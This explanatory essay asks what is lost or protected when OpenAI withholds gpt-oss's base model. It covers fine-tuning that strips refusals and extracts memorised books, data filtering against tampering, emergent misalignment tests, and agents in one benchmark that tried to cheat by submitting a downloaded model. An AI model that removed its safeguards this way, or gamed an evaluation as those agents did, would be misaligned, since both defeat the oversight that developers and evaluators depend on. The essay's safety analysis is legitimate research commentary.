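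The outcome depends on the fine-tuning data. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited models to refuse less, then fine-tuned them on OpenOrca, an instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of responses are refusals. SOLAR-10.7B returned fully to its original refusal rate, while Llama-3-8B kept 56% of the edit's effect. An edit that shortened responses held up better, which the researchers attribute to the lack of examples encouraging long ones. According to the paper, the behaviour recovered without reversing the edit to the weights. Because results varied between models, a recipe that works on one may not work equally well on gpt-oss.

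### What should return cheaply

A little training should restore the habit of continuing a document, because all three premises hold for it: the model learned to write documents in pretraining, post-training mostly changed its default behaviour, and web pages contain many examples. Stock refusals should also fade quickly when the prompt looks like ordinary text. Facts that the released model still stores but seldom expresses in prose should return easily too, since the update only has to change when the model uses them.

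There is much less reason to expect the update to restore the base model's behaviour in conversations, or the variety and confidence of its answers to direct questions. Web pages contain too few conversations and direct questions to correct these, and the ones they do contain may differ from those OpenAI used. Adding chats and exam questions to the recovery data would change the model's behaviour, but an outsider would have to guess how the base model responded to them.

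Recovery is harder to predict for code and scientific writing. Post-training may have left them nearly unchanged, with little to recover, or distillation may have changed them thoroughly. Facts that post-training overwrote are the least likely to return. Someone could reteach them from other sources, but the model's answers would then no longer be evidence of what OpenAI's base model knew.

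## Does withholding the base model keep dangerous knowledge or memorised text out of reach?

Someone who wants help with a weapon, or the text of a novel, only needs a model with that one ability, not an accurate copy of OpenAI's base model. So withholding a base model may do little to prevent misuse, even if nobody can reconstruct it accurately.

### The case for withholding

The best argument for withholding the base model is that it has not been trained to refuse requests. A post-trained model will usually decline to give dangerous instructions, so a person who wants them has to get around the refusal or remove it with further training. With a base model, that person could write the opening of a suitable document and let the model continue. Publishing the base model therefore removes an obstacle to misuse. The obstacle may be small, but small obstacles deter some people, especially those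 who are acting on impulse or have few technical skills. Since a release is permanent, a developer might reasonably keep every obstacle it can.

There seems to be no good measurement of how many misusers would give up at a step of this size. The number may be low, because one person can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for everyone else. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that many open models already have public "uncensored" versions. A person who gives up easily might also get further with an uncensored assistant than with a base model, which is awkward to ask questions of. Anyone who wants a base model can download one of DeepSeek's.

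People who make this argument may mean that withholding the base model keeps dangerous knowledge from the public, makes it harder to get, or prevents methods of misuse that need both the base and the post-trained model. Any of these could be true without the others.

The weakest argument for withholding the base model is that it keeps knowledge out of reach. Post-training seems to leave most of the base model's knowledge in place, so releasing the post-trained model releases that knowledge too. Withholding the base model keeps back only what post-training has overwritten, and nobody has measured how much that is for gpt-oss.

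There is some support for the claim that withholding the base model blocks misuse methods that need both models. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024), for example, describes a way to misuse a base model and its aligned version together. Without the base model, this method fails unless a similar model can take its place. Blocking such methods matters less if a misuser can get the same help from the finished model alone. That depends on how much effort it takes to remove the finished model's refusals, which OpenAI has tested.

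### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They played the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could not afford to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of additional training. The researchers used OpenAI's own tools and started from a nearly final version of the post-trained model.

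They reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On one of the biology tests, which asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model scored above OpenAI's rough baseline of 20% for human experts.

The refusals were therefore an obstacle for anyone who couldn't remove them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser. A base model without refusals could save some effort for someone who wants to misuse a model but lacks the skills to retrain one, but it would not come with the ability to browse the web.

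The researchers compared the modified model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

| OpenAI's biology test | Modified gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against the other open models |
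|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. These comparisons probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over the other open models, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same additional training.

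After the extra training, gpt-oss's score on professional-level hacking challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of the model scored below o3. The original model had never refused a task in these tests, so a base model's lack of refusals would not have helped an attacker here.

thezvi reports in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss-120b to have been at the High level in biology, but that he also thought releasing it made the world safer on balance. thezvi thought one of OpenAI's biology comparisons showed a potentially substantial jump over earlier open models.

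OpenAI's risk estimate did not rely on withholding the base model, because OpenAI assumed an attacker would start from the post-trained model. The safeguards OpenAI describes in the model card include filtering the pretraining data and training the model to refuse, but not withholding the base model.

However, none of the study's runs started from the base model, so it doesn't show whether the base would have been more dangerous. When Wallace and colleagues write that "base gpt-oss" had learned to use a browser, they mean the finished model before they modified it. They acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge about the world, and that further pretraining, for instance on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have achieved more than their method, but they did not test this. A base model might be a better starting point for such training, since it has no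 assistant behaviour for the new text to disturb. But the attacker would then have to teach it to reason and use tools, which OpenAI had already done for the finished model. The finished model is therefore probably the better choice for an attacker with the study's budget, though a much richer group might prefer the base.

The outside review doesn't answer this question either. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the testing and could be carried out within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR lists 8 as implemented and describes one more as partly addressed.

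That last recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were. Outsiders can compare gpt-oss's scores with those of other models, but they can't check how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds. None of the six recommendations that METR marked as urgent concerned the base model.

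### Changing what pretraining stores

A developer can try to keep knowledge out of both the base model and the finished model by filtering the base model's training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for this approach, citing evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Withholding the base model does not change what either model has learned.

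For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for hazardous material that it had built for GPT-4o and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of that cut, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, which hadn't had the same cut, and compared it with gpt-oss. o4-mini did no better in biology, although the researchers had expected it to because the two models were similar on general tests. Halving the data seems to have had little effect, perhaps because the remaining half still covered most of the important facts several times over.

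The comparison is rough, since the two models probably differ in other ways. The researchers see a possible benefit in that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But halving the text on a subject is very different from removing a fact completely.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A more selective filter sent suspicious documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. This filter used less than 1% as much computing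 as training the model.

The researchers measured biology knowledge that is related to threats but not itself dangerous. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

The filtered models still substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training on biology papers. Other safeguards for open models usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

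In another test, closer to what Morris did, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. A safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge about threats. A short run on general text can bring back knowledge that post-training has suppressed, but not knowledge that the model never learned.

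These results are impressive compared with those of other safeguards, but the attack was cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report that it took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. That is less than a twentieth of the computing used in Morris's final run. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget of $1 million, nearly 10,000 times as much, so the experiment can't show that filtering would stop that attacker.

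Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A safeguard added after pretraining made them worse at this, but none of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers by itself. But the researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model may add little in those cases.

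A later study questions how much of the resistance to fine-tuning comes from missing knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, used two of the same models. They rewrote some of the weights in an equivalent form, so that each model gave the same outputs as before but responded differently to training. They then trained each model on biology questions for 293 steps, three times each:

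| Model | Form of the weights | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | Original | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model before the rewriting, but did as well on the training questions afterwards. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model seem resistant, even though it had seen all the data. Slow learning in such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

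Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no protection against fine-tuning, which somewhat overstates their results. On questions that weren't in the training set, which are a better measure of knowledge, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one. With three runs each and large differences between runs, it is hard to tell whether this gap is real. The test was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in "Deep Ignorance", and it doesn't contradict the finding that filtered models start with less of the knowledge. The test does show that nobody should treat a number of training steps as a guarantee.

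In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering. They filtered out medical text and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to predict such text badly. Bringing a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size. Medical text is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and given Rosati and colleagues' result, someone should check whether the advantage survives a rewriting of the weights.

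Filtering also works selectively in protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights.

If filtering the training data works well enough, a developer has less reason to withhold the base model. O'Brien and colleagues let anyone download their filtered base models, which had no formal training in following instructions. They relied on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the models rather than on training them to refuse, so a misuser had no refusals to remove.

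### Memorised books

Developers can't rely on filtering as much for copyrighted books, because they often want a model to learn from good writing. Withholding the base model might help more here, since a base model will readily continue the first page of a novel.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 open models. The researchers took 100-token passages from each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, which is the product of the individual token probabilities. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the product is 0.5⁵⁰, or less than one in a thousand trillion. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about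 87% per token. A model almost never reaches that level on a passage it hasn't memorised.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's models, had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. Cooper and colleagues tested only models that continue text, because their method doesn't suit chatbots. Their results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about base models, but little about how much post-training helps keep memorised text out of reach.

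Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* with Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta has published both versions. They also fine-tuned the instruction-following version to expand plot summaries into full text, using novels by Haruki Murakami, and then tested it on books by other authors. They measured the percentage of a book's words that the model reproduced in matching runs of at least five words.

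| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of each book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-following model | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Instruction-following model after fine-tuning | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Post-training greatly reduced the copying, but fine-tuning on a different author's books brought most of it back. The lowest copying score after fine-tuning was about twice the highest score before it. The fine-tuning data did not contain the copied books, so they must still have been in the instruction-following model's weights.

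These percentages combine the matches from 100 samples for each excerpt, so they make the copying sound more continuous than it usually was. In similar tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o reproducing 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

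Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as using Murakami's, but machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues think Woolf's novels work because they were almost certainly in the pretraining data, so training on them restores access to what the model learned then. Morris's web pages probably resemble OpenAI's pretraining data too, which may help explain how his version could reproduce three of six book excerpts.

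Other studies suggest that a small change is enough to undo the protection. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found that fine-tuning did this in instruction-following Llama 3.1 by changing only a tiny fraction of the weights, mostly in the lower layers. Liu and colleagues also describe work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned commercial models to return to plain text completion and extracted memorised passages of at least 50 tokens.

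Nobody seems to have made the same measurements on gpt-oss. OpenAI may well have trained it to avoid quoting protected text. thezvi relays complaints that gpt-oss won't acknowledge well-known song lyrics and names the wrong songs, although one user found that it would sometimes complete a line. Larger models also tend to memorise more, and the gpt-oss models are much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so they may have memorised fewer whole books.

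Withholding a base model makes casual copying of memorised text harder. Someone with Llama's base model can get long passages by typing the opening words, while someone with only the finished model has to fine-tune it first. That extra step is useful for preventing accidental copying by ordinary users, but it would do little to stop a publisher's expert witness, who could fine-tune the model.

### What courts have ruled

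The legal value of that barrier depends on which act a court treats as infringement. Liu and colleagues discuss three relevant rulings from 2025, none of which concerned a withheld base model.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found no infringement in the UK because the image model Stable Diffusion did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues think that evidence of copies in the weights might have changed the outcome. Such evidence could also expose a developer to claims in every country where people can download the model, even if the developer trained it somewhere with more permissive laws.

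US courts ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that copying books to train a model was fair use, which does not require the owners' permission. The *Bartz* ruling did not extend to the claims about pirated books, and the parties later settled. According to Liu and colleagues, a key factor in both cases was the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the books in their output.

If a court decides that weights containing a memorised book are a copy of it, withholding the base model won't help much, because the finished model's weights contain the book too. Cooper and colleagues note that a court could order a developer to destroy an infringing model, though this would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

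Withholding the base model could help a developer in a copyright case if the court looks mainly at the model's output. The developer has a better defence with an instruction-following model that rarely reproduces a book than with a base model that recites it. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report, saying that effective limits on a model's output can count in the developer's favour.

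It is unclear whether a court would consider those limits effective. In the Google Books case, an appeals court accepted Google's scanning of whole books partly because the company kept the scans secure. Google also seems to check Gemini's output for copied text, since the model sometimes stops and returns an empty response that names the book. A developer that releases open weights can't check output this way. Publishers could argue that a safeguard is inadequate if a few days of fine-tuning can remove it. The developer could answer that whoever did the fine-tuning is responsible for the copying. None of these three rulings settles which argument is right.

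## What researchers and developers lose without the base model

A person who wants one dangerous ability or one memorised novel can usually get it from the finished model, but researchers often need the base model itself to learn what a model was like before post-training. Other developers may want it as a starting point for their own assistants. A base-like model such as Morris's can replace the original in some of this work. It can't be used to measure the effect of post-training, because it has been through that post-training too.

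### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Model diffing means comparing a base model with its post-trained version to find what post-training changed inside. Because the two have the same layers and started from the same weights, a researcher can give both the same text, record their activations (the numbers each layer computes) and compare them position by position, or move parts of one model into the other.

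Laubrock studied whether models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. He measured how often a model rated an AI text as more AI-like than a human one. Guessing would give 50%. When the base and post-trained versions of a model got exactly the same prompt, the post-trained version did worse in 14 of 18 comparisons.

For three base models, he could also use checkpoints from between the stages of post-training. He reports the results as d′, a statistic that is zero at 50%. Converted to percentages, some of them are:

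| Model | Texts | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Textbook summaries | 47% | 36% | 38% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Textbook summaries | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | Newspaper articles | 66% | 52% | 51% |

In these cases, imitating example dialogues caused the damage, and the later stages added little to it. There were exceptions, and the wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings that Laubrock tried, so the decline holds on average but not for every model.

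He built hybrids of the two models to find where in the network the change acts. When he took the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the hybrid scored 66%, slightly above the base model. The reverse combination scored 36%. The early layers were therefore enough to account for the difference.

He also copied activations at layer 16 from the base model into the fine-tuned Apertus model. Copying those for the text itself hardly changed the fine-tuned model's judgements, but copying those for the question that followed raised its score from 49% to 61%. So by the middle of the network, fine-tuning had mostly changed how the model used the text to answer the question.

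A base-like model would give misleading results in these experiments. The released weights W' are the base weights W plus D, the change from post-training. Morris's model has weights W' + A, where A is his adapter. Subtracting W' from his model's weights gives A, so the comparison measures how training on 20,000 web pages changed gpt-oss and gives no direct information about D.

If Morris changed only layers 7, 15 and 23, as jxm states on the model page, the first seven layers of his model are the same as OpenAI's, so swapping them in the hybrid experiment would change nothing. This could mislead a researcher into concluding that the effects of post-training come from changes to later layers, when in Apertus the early ones mattered most.

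Other diffing methods have the same problem. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared list of features, or recurring patterns, from two models' activations and shows which features belong to only one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested an improved version on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. The improved version found features that caused the trained behaviour in all ten, compared with six for an earlier method. Outsiders can use such methods on their own fine-tunes of gpt-oss, because they have the checkpoint those started from, but they can't use them on OpenAI's post-training, because the base model hasn't been released.

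Without the base model, researchers can compare gpt-oss with a different model instead. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared gpt-oss-20b with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on Qwen3-8B, using activations from the middle layers on 100 million tokens of web pages and chats. This can reveal how two finished models differ, but the models had different designs, pretraining data and post-training, any of which could have caused a given difference.

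Some experiments also need a model that has never had instruction training. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when a prompt uses examples or an instruction to set a task, such as naming a country's capital. For each kind of prompt, they found the 20 attention heads that contributed most and added up their average outputs to get a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task with no examples or instructions in the prompt.

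Vectors made from instructions worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. But a vector taken from a post-trained model could steer its base model, which suggests that the base model could already do the task and mainly lacked a way to start it from an instruction. Davidson and colleagues used OLMo 2's checkpoints to trace the instruction vectors to supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Successfully steering Morris's model in the same way would show very little, because OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions.

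### Blending the two sets of weights

The blends of base and finished models that scored so well on language tasks come from a method called partial adaptation. It takes a weighted average of every weight:

(1 − t) × base + t × finished

At t = 0 this is the base model, and at t = 1 it is the finished one. İrsoy and colleagues tried nine values of t for each model, in steps of one eighth. The best value was often between 0.5 and 0.6. The gain over both originals was more than half a point in 15 of the 18 models, and never more than 2.5 points.

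Large models can lose little conversational ability when blended with their base model. At t = 5/8, Llama-2 70B scored 5.9% higher (relative) than the finished model on the language tasks, while its win rate on open-ended requests fell by no more than 1%. With the same limit on the drop in win rate, Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.7%. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that developers could blend in some of the base model as a last step of post-training, and they think Meta may already have done something similar with Llama 3.3 by averaging checkpoints. OpenAI could do this with gpt-oss, but users can't because the base model hasn't been released.

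Suppose a weight is 0.70 in the base model and 0.74 in the released one. An equal blend sets it to 0.72. If fine-tuning on web pages moved the released weight to 0.73, then blending this base-like version with the released model gives 0.735 instead. And if the adapter didn't touch that weight, the blend leaves it at 0.74 whatever the value of t. In general,

(1 − t)(W' + A) + tW' = W' + (1 − t)A

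D has dropped out, so t only sets how strongly the adapter acts. Such a blend might still do better than gpt-oss on short, structured tasks, where a chatty answer is a nuisance, and this would be easy to test. A gain would be useful to anyone who runs the model. But fine-tuning on web text could have produced that gain by itself, so it would not show that OpenAI's post-training had made the model any less capable.

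### Reinforcement learning from the base model

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of its V3 model, skipping the usual stage of training on example dialogues. R1-Zero still learned to write long chains of reasoning. Because its post-training included no examples to imitate, this behavior had to come from the reinforcement learning or from something already in the base model. DeepSeek had published that base model, so other people could look for early signs of the behavior in it.

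Olmo 3 now allows a more careful version of this experiment. Its 7B reasoning and RL-Zero models share a base, so researchers can compare reinforcement learning with and without prior imitation training. The base is not entirely free of imitation, because its mid-training data included thinking traces. Researchers who suspect the traces explain a result can repeat the run from a checkpoint saved before mid-training.

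Starting from a post-trained checkpoint makes the results much harder to interpret. If a researcher trains gpt-oss-20b on a new set of mathematics problems and the share of attempts in which the model checks its own work rises from 60% to 80%, the new training added 20 points. But OpenAI's base model may have checked its work 5% of the time or 50%, so the researcher can't tell how much of the habit reinforcement learning produced overall.

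A base-like start could make this worse. Fine-tuning on web pages might lower the share to 5%, because web pages seldom contain that kind of checking. If the share then rose to 80% after a short run, reinforcement learning would seem to have created a new ability, when it might only have brought back a habit that OpenAI had trained in. Morris's version can still reason when a prompt uses the chat template, and Huang and colleagues found that behaviours that have been trained in and then trained out return faster the next time. A base-like model is therefore a poor choice for showing that reinforcement learning taught a model something from scratch.

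The same caution applies to supervised training. Laubrock tested whether training data could set the direction of a model's judgements about AI-written texts. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some runs added about 2,000 judgements of news articles with correct or random labels. On separate newspaper texts, the model scored 94% with correct labels and 48% with random ones. Ai2's own fine-tuned checkpoint scored 35%. If Laubrock had started from that checkpoint, he could not have separated the effect of correcting its existing bias from the effect of teaching a new judgement.

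His experiment does not explain how Ai2's checkpoint acquired its bias. The 20,000 conversations came from the collection Ai2 used, but training on them alone left the model's judgements close to those of the base model. To find the examples responsible, he suggests training on more of the collection or leaving out parts of it, which also requires starting from the base model.

### Building a different assistant

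A developer who wants a new assistant cares mainly about how good the result is, so a base-like model could replace the original base if it trains well. But a developer starting from the original base would not have to remove the refusals, chat format and reliance on certain tools that OpenAI trained into gpt-oss. Interconnects reports an early tester's complaint that gpt-oss would call tools that were used in its training but were not available to it.

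Against that, good post-training is hard to reproduce. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave AI agents a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and asked them to raise the score as far as they could. They used four base models and seven tests, with these average results:

| Model | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% |
| Base model with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
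| Best agent (using Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% |
| Developer's own instruction-following version | 51.1% |

The agents' gain is smaller than it looks, since a few examples in the prompt achieved much of it without any training. Opus 4.6 dates from early 2026, and newer agents may well do better. Still, the large gap suggests that most people who want a general assistant would do better to download the finished model, and that they lose little when the base model is withheld.

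Access to the base model matters more for specialised models. One agent trained the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B to write commands for outside software and scored 89% on a test of that skill, while Google's own assistant version scored 67%. Another run took SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official version. The agents had an advantage because they were preparing for a single test, while Google had to build a model for many uses.

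The results don't show that the base model was the better place to start. Testing that would require giving the same agent the same ten hours with Google's finished model, which Rank and colleagues forbade because they wanted to measure the agent's own work. Some agents tried to cheat by downloading a finished model and submitting it. A program checked each run, and any run it caught cheating received the base model's score. Nobody could add gpt-oss to this benchmark on the same terms, because its starting score would already include the effects of OpenAI's post-training.

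Laubrock compared the two starting points more directly, though with examples in the prompt instead of training. He gave base and post-trained models 16 labelled texts before each one they had to judge. The examples helped both kinds of model, and neither gained consistently more. The base model was still ahead in all five comparisons. On short chat messages, for instance, Gemma 3 4B reached 63% as a base model and 42% after post-training. At least for this judgement, examples did not make up for what post-training had done. The judgement is unusual, however, and a developer teaching a model to write software might find the opposite.

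### Using a base-like model in research

The anonymous test of emergent misalignment on Morris's model is a useful case because researchers had already tested much the same thing on true base models, to see whether the effect depends on post-training. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who first described the effect, says in *Emergent Misalignment* that it does not. His group fine-tuned base models on insecure code and found them even more misaligned than instruction-following models when both were asked in the same way. The questions needed a special format because the base models otherwise replied with more code.

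OpenAI also relied on a true base model when it studied the effect in GPT-4o. It trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, on the base model underlying GPT-4o. The researchers chose the base model because they expected the important features to have formed during pretraining. Using the autoencoder, they found a feature for a "misaligned persona". In a later study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI searched the same set of features for those that became least active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then adjusted them to test whether they affected the misalignment.

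*Emergent misalignment prompting jxm/gpt-oss-20b-base* describes a much simpler test that used two samples of insecure code in the prompt and no training. The prompt labelled the speakers "User 1" and "User 2" and left out OpenAI's chat template. This was sensible because the template would have made the model act like the reasoning assistant again.

Either result from Morris's model would be open to doubt. The harmful advice the experimenter got could come from remnants of OpenAI's post-training. Harmless advice would not have shown that the original base model would also give harmless advice, because OpenAI's later study suggests that features of a helpful assistant can suppress misalignment, and Morris's model probably still has them. A researcher could reasonably use Morris's model to work out the prompts and scoring, then run the real experiment on a model whose base is public.

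### Would Olmo do instead?

Researchers who want a base model can download Olmo 3, which is the better choice for most of the questions above. They can use it to learn at which stage a behaviour usually appears, whether reinforcement learning works without imitation, or how well a new diffing method performs.

Even if OpenAI released the base model of gpt-oss, Olmo would be more useful for some purposes because its training data is open. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This fits his finding that fine-tuning improved OLMo 2's answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but made the models worse on average at recognising AI-written texts. No one could run the same search for gpt-oss without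 OpenAI's data.

Results from one model family don't always hold for another. The base versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly, while those of OLMo 2 and Apertus needed fine-tuning to get them right. OLMo 2 and Apertus also improved in different ways. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement itself into the base model, which transferred 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2 at layer 12 but at most 23% in Apertus at any layer. Someone who generalized from OLMo 2 alone would have been wrong about Apertus, and has little reason to be more confident about gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained on undisclosed data with a great deal of distillation.

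Researchers may also have questions about gpt-oss itself, such as how good OpenAI's pretraining was. *No Second Run* (2026) compares a new 30-billion-weight model with six others of roughly similar size on 13 tests, all before post-training. The new model averaged 73.13, behind Qwen3.5 at 76.67 and just ahead of one of NVIDIA's models at 73.07. The comparison covers only models with public base checkpoints, which excludes gpt-oss-20b. Using Morris's version instead would credit OpenAI's pretraining with whatever the model had learned in post-training.

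Without the base model, outsiders also can't easily check whether the safety filter that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss's pretraining data worked. When gpt-oss fails a question about biology, they can't easily tell whether the model never learned the answer or post-training made it harder to get. If the base model answered correctly, the filter could not be the reason for the failure. Removing the refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did, helps narrow down the cause but doesn't restore facts that post-training may have overwritten.

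Without the base model, it is also harder to tell whether a model's odd failures come from pretraining or post-training. *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model* discusses why gpt-oss failed to see that a man's affair could be used as leverage. A commenter there bet that Morris's version of gpt-oss, if given new instruction training, would do as well as Qwen models of similar size. If it did worse, the cause could be a weakness from pretraining or damage from post-training that Morris's small update hadn't removed. Running the same test on the true base model would rule out the second possibility.

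OpenAI could answer some of these questions by testing its base model and publishing the scores, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Outsiders would have to trust those scores, which is one reason a user gave for asking Alibaba to release the weights.
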